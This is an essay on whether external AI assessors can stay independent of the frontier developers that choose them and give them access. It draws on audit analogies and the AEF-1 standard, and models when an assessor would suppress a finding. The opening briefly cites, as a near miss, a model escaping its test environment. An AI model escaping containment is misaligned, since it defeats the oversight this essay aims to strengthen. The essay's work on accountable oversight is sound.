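The aviation scheme would be the easiest to copy. An employee could report a near miss, such as a model that escaped its test environment, to a body with no power over the developer and no commercial ties to it. That body would remove the names and send an urgent warning to other developers. Concealing identities would be harder than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft while only a few companies build frontier models. Employees would also need protection from dismissal, which a promise of anonymity like NASA's could not provide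 on its own. Because of the dismissals at OpenAI, few employees would be likely to rely on an informal promise.

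## How assessors come to depend on the companies they assess

When a private assessor is the only outsider who knows about a serious problem at a developer, the public depends on that assessor's willingness to report it. An assessor or regulator is "captured" when it serves the interests of those it should be checking. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. An assessor might soften one sentence to keep a company friendly, then drop a weak claim a month later for the same reason. METR has admitted that its need for good working relationships affected some of its smaller decisions in early 2026.

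### Where the pressure comes from

Developers mostly choose their own assessors. In October Anthropic announced that it was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It argued that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Those are sensible criteria, but Anthropic also decided who met them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) complains that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is slightly overstated, since CAISI tested DeepSeek's downloadable models without needing permission, but it is close to the truth for unreleased models.

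Letting companies choose their assessors can bias the published results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent assessor has a 30% chance of missing. A company that hires one assessor has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it can hire three and publish only the most favourable report, its chance of having a clean one to publish rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the assessors' errors are independent.

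Money is the most familiar source of pressure. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", which let it use the companies' models. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR would otherwise have to spend a great deal on them. The objection has some merit because a company could withdraw the tokens after a critical report, and METR would then have to pay heavily for them or do less research.

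An assessor that paid for its own tokens would still need the company to give it access. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can revoke theirs. Losing access to unreleased models would also make it harder for an assessor to attract donors and researchers.

A company can also influence who does an assessment. OpenAI, for example, may screen the staff Transluce sends for its pilot. Even if a company rejects no one, an assessor that expects it to object to an outspoken researcher may send someone else.

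The last source of pressure is the staff's own careers. A former employee of a developer has the great advantage of knowing where its records are and which official accounts to doubt. But that person may be judging friends' work, and a current assessor may hope for a job at the company, where salaries are far higher. The law professor James Kwak uses "cultural capture" to describe how regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they know and admire the people in it. METR has disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

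### When it pays to suppress a finding

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. An assessor has found something unflattering and must decide whether to publish it. Let B be the benefit of publishing, including a clear conscience and a reputation for candour. Let p be the chance that publishing costs the assessor its future access, and V the value of that access. Publishing is then worth B − pV. If the assessor suppresses the finding, there is a chance q that outsiders find out, and the assessor then suffers a loss L, so suppression is worth −qL. The assessor publishes if

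B + qL > pV.

Suppose B is 2, L is 10, p is 0.5 and V is 8. The expected cost of publishing, pV, is 4. If q is 0.3, the left side, B + qL, is 5 and the assessor publishes. If q is 0.1, the left side is 3, and the same assessor with the same finding keeps quiet because they are less likely to be caught. The threshold is q = (pV − B)/L, or 0.2.

Secrecy therefore encourages suppression by lowering q, in part because fewer people know about a finding. At the strictest of the six confidentiality levels described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. That protects the company's legitimate secrets but leaves fewer people who could notice that a finding had disappeared. If each person who knew of a suppressed finding had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, q would be 19%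 with four people and 23% with five. The assessor in the example would publish the finding if five people knew and suppress it if four did.

Some of the arrangements that assessors have negotiated give them more reason to publish. A redaction statement raises L, the loss an assessor suffers if a withheld problem comes out, because an assessor who has assured readers that nothing important is missing will look dishonest if they learn otherwise. Admitting a second assessor raises q, the chance that the problem comes out. If the second assessor has a 20% chance of finding and publishing the same problem, q rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the first assessor does better to publish.

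Having more assessors can also make matters worse, because a company with many to choose from can easily replace a critical one, which raises p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the assessor will publish only if q is above 0.44. Competition among assessors is therefore most useful when the company cannot drop one without the public hearing about it. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would help more directly. If it cut p to 0.25, the assessor in the example would publish whenever there was any chance of discovery.

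The inequality treats the assessor as a single person who calculates coldly. Most people in this field took the work because they worry about AI, so B may be large. The inequality also leaves out self-deception. An assessor that wants to keep its access may sincerely come to see an awkward finding as unimportant, and so never face a decision about whether to suppress it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

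The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires many heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits by private firms, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, and published the results in 2013.

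About half the plants, chosen by lottery, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

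Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), and their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the rules.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ from the average), with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the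 state.

Each change corresponds to a term in the inequality. Random assignment lowers p, because a plant can no longer punish a strict auditor by hiring another. Central payment lowers V. Back-checks raise q, and the bonus for accuracy raises B. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed, and a government that copied only the cheapest change might gain little.

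The result is harder to apply to AI. An engineer who returns to a chimney can measure the same thing again, and a second team could likewise rerun a capability evaluation or reread a sample of transcripts. But two honest experts may disagree about what the transcripts imply. Back-checks would therefore work better for assessors who establish facts than for those who judge what the facts imply. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the audits became honest, whereas frontier developers in the US face no such threat.

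### Enron's auditor

Enron, an American energy company, chose Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, as its auditor and paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of that for work other than auditing. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and many of them went to work for Enron. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about an in-house Andersen expert who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took the expert off the Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

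Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client. But the partners in Houston depended on Enron for much of their income and standing. They received most of the benefit of keeping the client, while the loss from a scandal would be shared with 85,000 colleagues. An AI assessor could face the same problem on a smaller scale if one of its researchers wanted a job at the developer, because the researcher would benefit from the job while the organisation would suffer the embarrassment of a scandal.

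A reader of Buck Shlegeris's notes on LessWrong compared today's AI assessors to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Shlegeris agreed that the tension between assessing companies and depending on them was concerning, but said that his own group, Redwood Research, was mostly free of it. He said Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and losing them would be "by no means an existential threat". However, an assessor that can do without access will often have to judge a company with less evidence.

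After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, banned auditors from doing most consulting for their audit clients, and made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. It also created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies, but companies still pay for their own audits.

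### AEF-1 and its loopholes

AI assessors have started to write rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued the AEF-1 standard, dated 4 December 2025. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation, and complete a checklist. The Forum wants conditions like these to become increasingly standardised and enforced.

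Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how one member applies the standard. Transluce holds no equity in developers and bars staff from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, including through a spouse or dependant. It may accept payment for evaluations but had done no paid ones by early November 2026. It also discloses how much of its revenue comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

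Those are large shares for an organisation that evaluates both companies' models. The donations could make Transluce lenient towards Anthropic, but they could also make it harsh towards OpenAI, where it is now starting a pilot. Transluce's policy addresses this by requiring its evaluations to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees. However, the policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they donated, so a donation from a founder who left last year with a large shareholding would not count towards the 38%.

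In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, takes funding from an investor's charity, and accepts a well-paid job at the company while evaluating it. None of the specific questions on the checklist would catch this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers it, but the evaluator decides what counts as a conflict.

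Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection concerns jobs. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not whether they left such a job last month or are discussing an offer. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered "No" to the employment question in its November study of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators had been discussing a job there. METR disclosed the job offer elsewhere, but the checklist did not require it to.

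Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer being assessed from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is about to assess OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the assessment. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rule against control by rivals would still be useful, because a rival could gain from an unfairly harsh report and from what the assessor learned inside the company.

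Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, such as the sister in his example who now owns the evaluator's shares. He objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that companies can use future access to influence assessors. Stricter rules could fix the first two problems but not the third, because no disclosure rule makes an assessor less keen to get access again.

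Bak-Coleman establishes that assessors have many ties that could bias them, but he does not identify any case in which an assessor changed a finding because of those ties, so he goes too far in calling these evaluations "clearly captured". METR called Anthropic's August argument "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment, and Apollo publicly complained about OpenAI three weeks into its pilot. Captured assessors would be unlikely to do either. Such cases are still weak evidence of independence, because readers cannot see what the assessors left out.

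### Attacks over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its wealthiest supporters invested early in AI companies and gave heavily to research on AI's dangers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the resulting links among the forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity linked to the movement, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an oil industry overseen this way.

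Gyges makes a similar case against METR. Coefficient Giving, the largest source of charitable money for AI safety, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving, but says METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

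The attacks became political in September, when the companies began promising to let assessors in. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluation groups were too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out individuals at METR and pointed out that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing addresses only part of the concern, because someone can be in talks about a post long before taking it up. There is no public evidence that the connection affected the investigation.

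The two complaints about assessors imply opposite errors. An assessor close to a company has a reason to understate the danger, so a reader worried about company ties should be most suspicious when METR calls a risk low. An assessor may overstate the danger if it shares effective altruists' fears about AI, or if its donors give more when the danger looks greater. A reader worried about ideology should therefore be most suspicious when METR calls a risk high. Neither concern justifies ignoring a measurement that others can repeat.

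Curi reports that the main reply from AI companies and safety officials is that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is largely true. An outsider who has never trained a large model may not know what to ask for. Gyges says METR has about 35 staff, few of whom evaluate models, and considers this far too few to check a company with thousands of employees. Excluding everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry would make the shortage worse.

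The shortage of evaluators is a reason to let people with ties to the companies take part, but not to hide those ties. If AEF-1 adopted a 48-month look-back today, it would reach back to the weeks after ChatGPT's launch and cover almost everyone who has helped to build a modern chatbot. Many evaluators would have ties to declare, but they could all keep working.

When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI assessor could use a similar compromise for its staff's closest ties to a developer. A former employee of the developer could search the company's records and explain them, while colleagues without such ties decided what the evidence meant. A team of six might need only two or three such colleagues.

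The other candidates also have problems. Large contractors such as Booz Allen have little connection to effective altruism, but they evaluate AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These rivals would have the expertise and no wish to be lenient, but they would also have strong incentives to exaggerate faults and copy secrets.

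### Changing who chooses and who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, goes beyond disclosure by proposing standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and by proposing waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board that Congress created after Enron, would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

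| Proposal | Main effect on an assessor's choice |
|---|---|
| Standard terms that prevent shopping | Lowers p, since a company cannot easily replace a critic |
| New ways of paying auditors | Lowers V for the organisation |
| Waiting periods between jobs | Lowers V for the individual |
| Legal protection for good-faith audits | Makes publishing less costly |
| An auditor of auditors | Raises q through inspections and L through the threat of losing accreditation |

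The table omits a drawback of waiting periods. If a researcher must wait two years before moving from a developer to an assessor, their knowledge of the developer's systems will be badly out of date. A wait before moving from an assessor to a developer does less harm, because it discourages staff from trying to please their next employer without depriving the assessor of recent expertise. It would still make the job less attractive to people who want to keep their options open.

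The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would handle both accreditation and funding. It could copy much of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the clearinghouse would assign each company an accredited assessor by lot. Even with only five qualified assessors, a lottery would take the choice away from the company. A developer might have a genuine security objection to a particular assessor, so the clearinghouse could allow each company one refusal and publish any refusals. A second assessor could recheck a random sample of the first one's work.

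Under such a plan, assessors would still depend on the companies if the companies controlled the clearinghouse. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the industry. If that body accredited assessors, the three companies would be choosing the people who accredit their auditors. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would give the government final approval of the standards. That would reduce the companies' control, but it would give more control to an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed and has already told its own testing centre to stop publishing.
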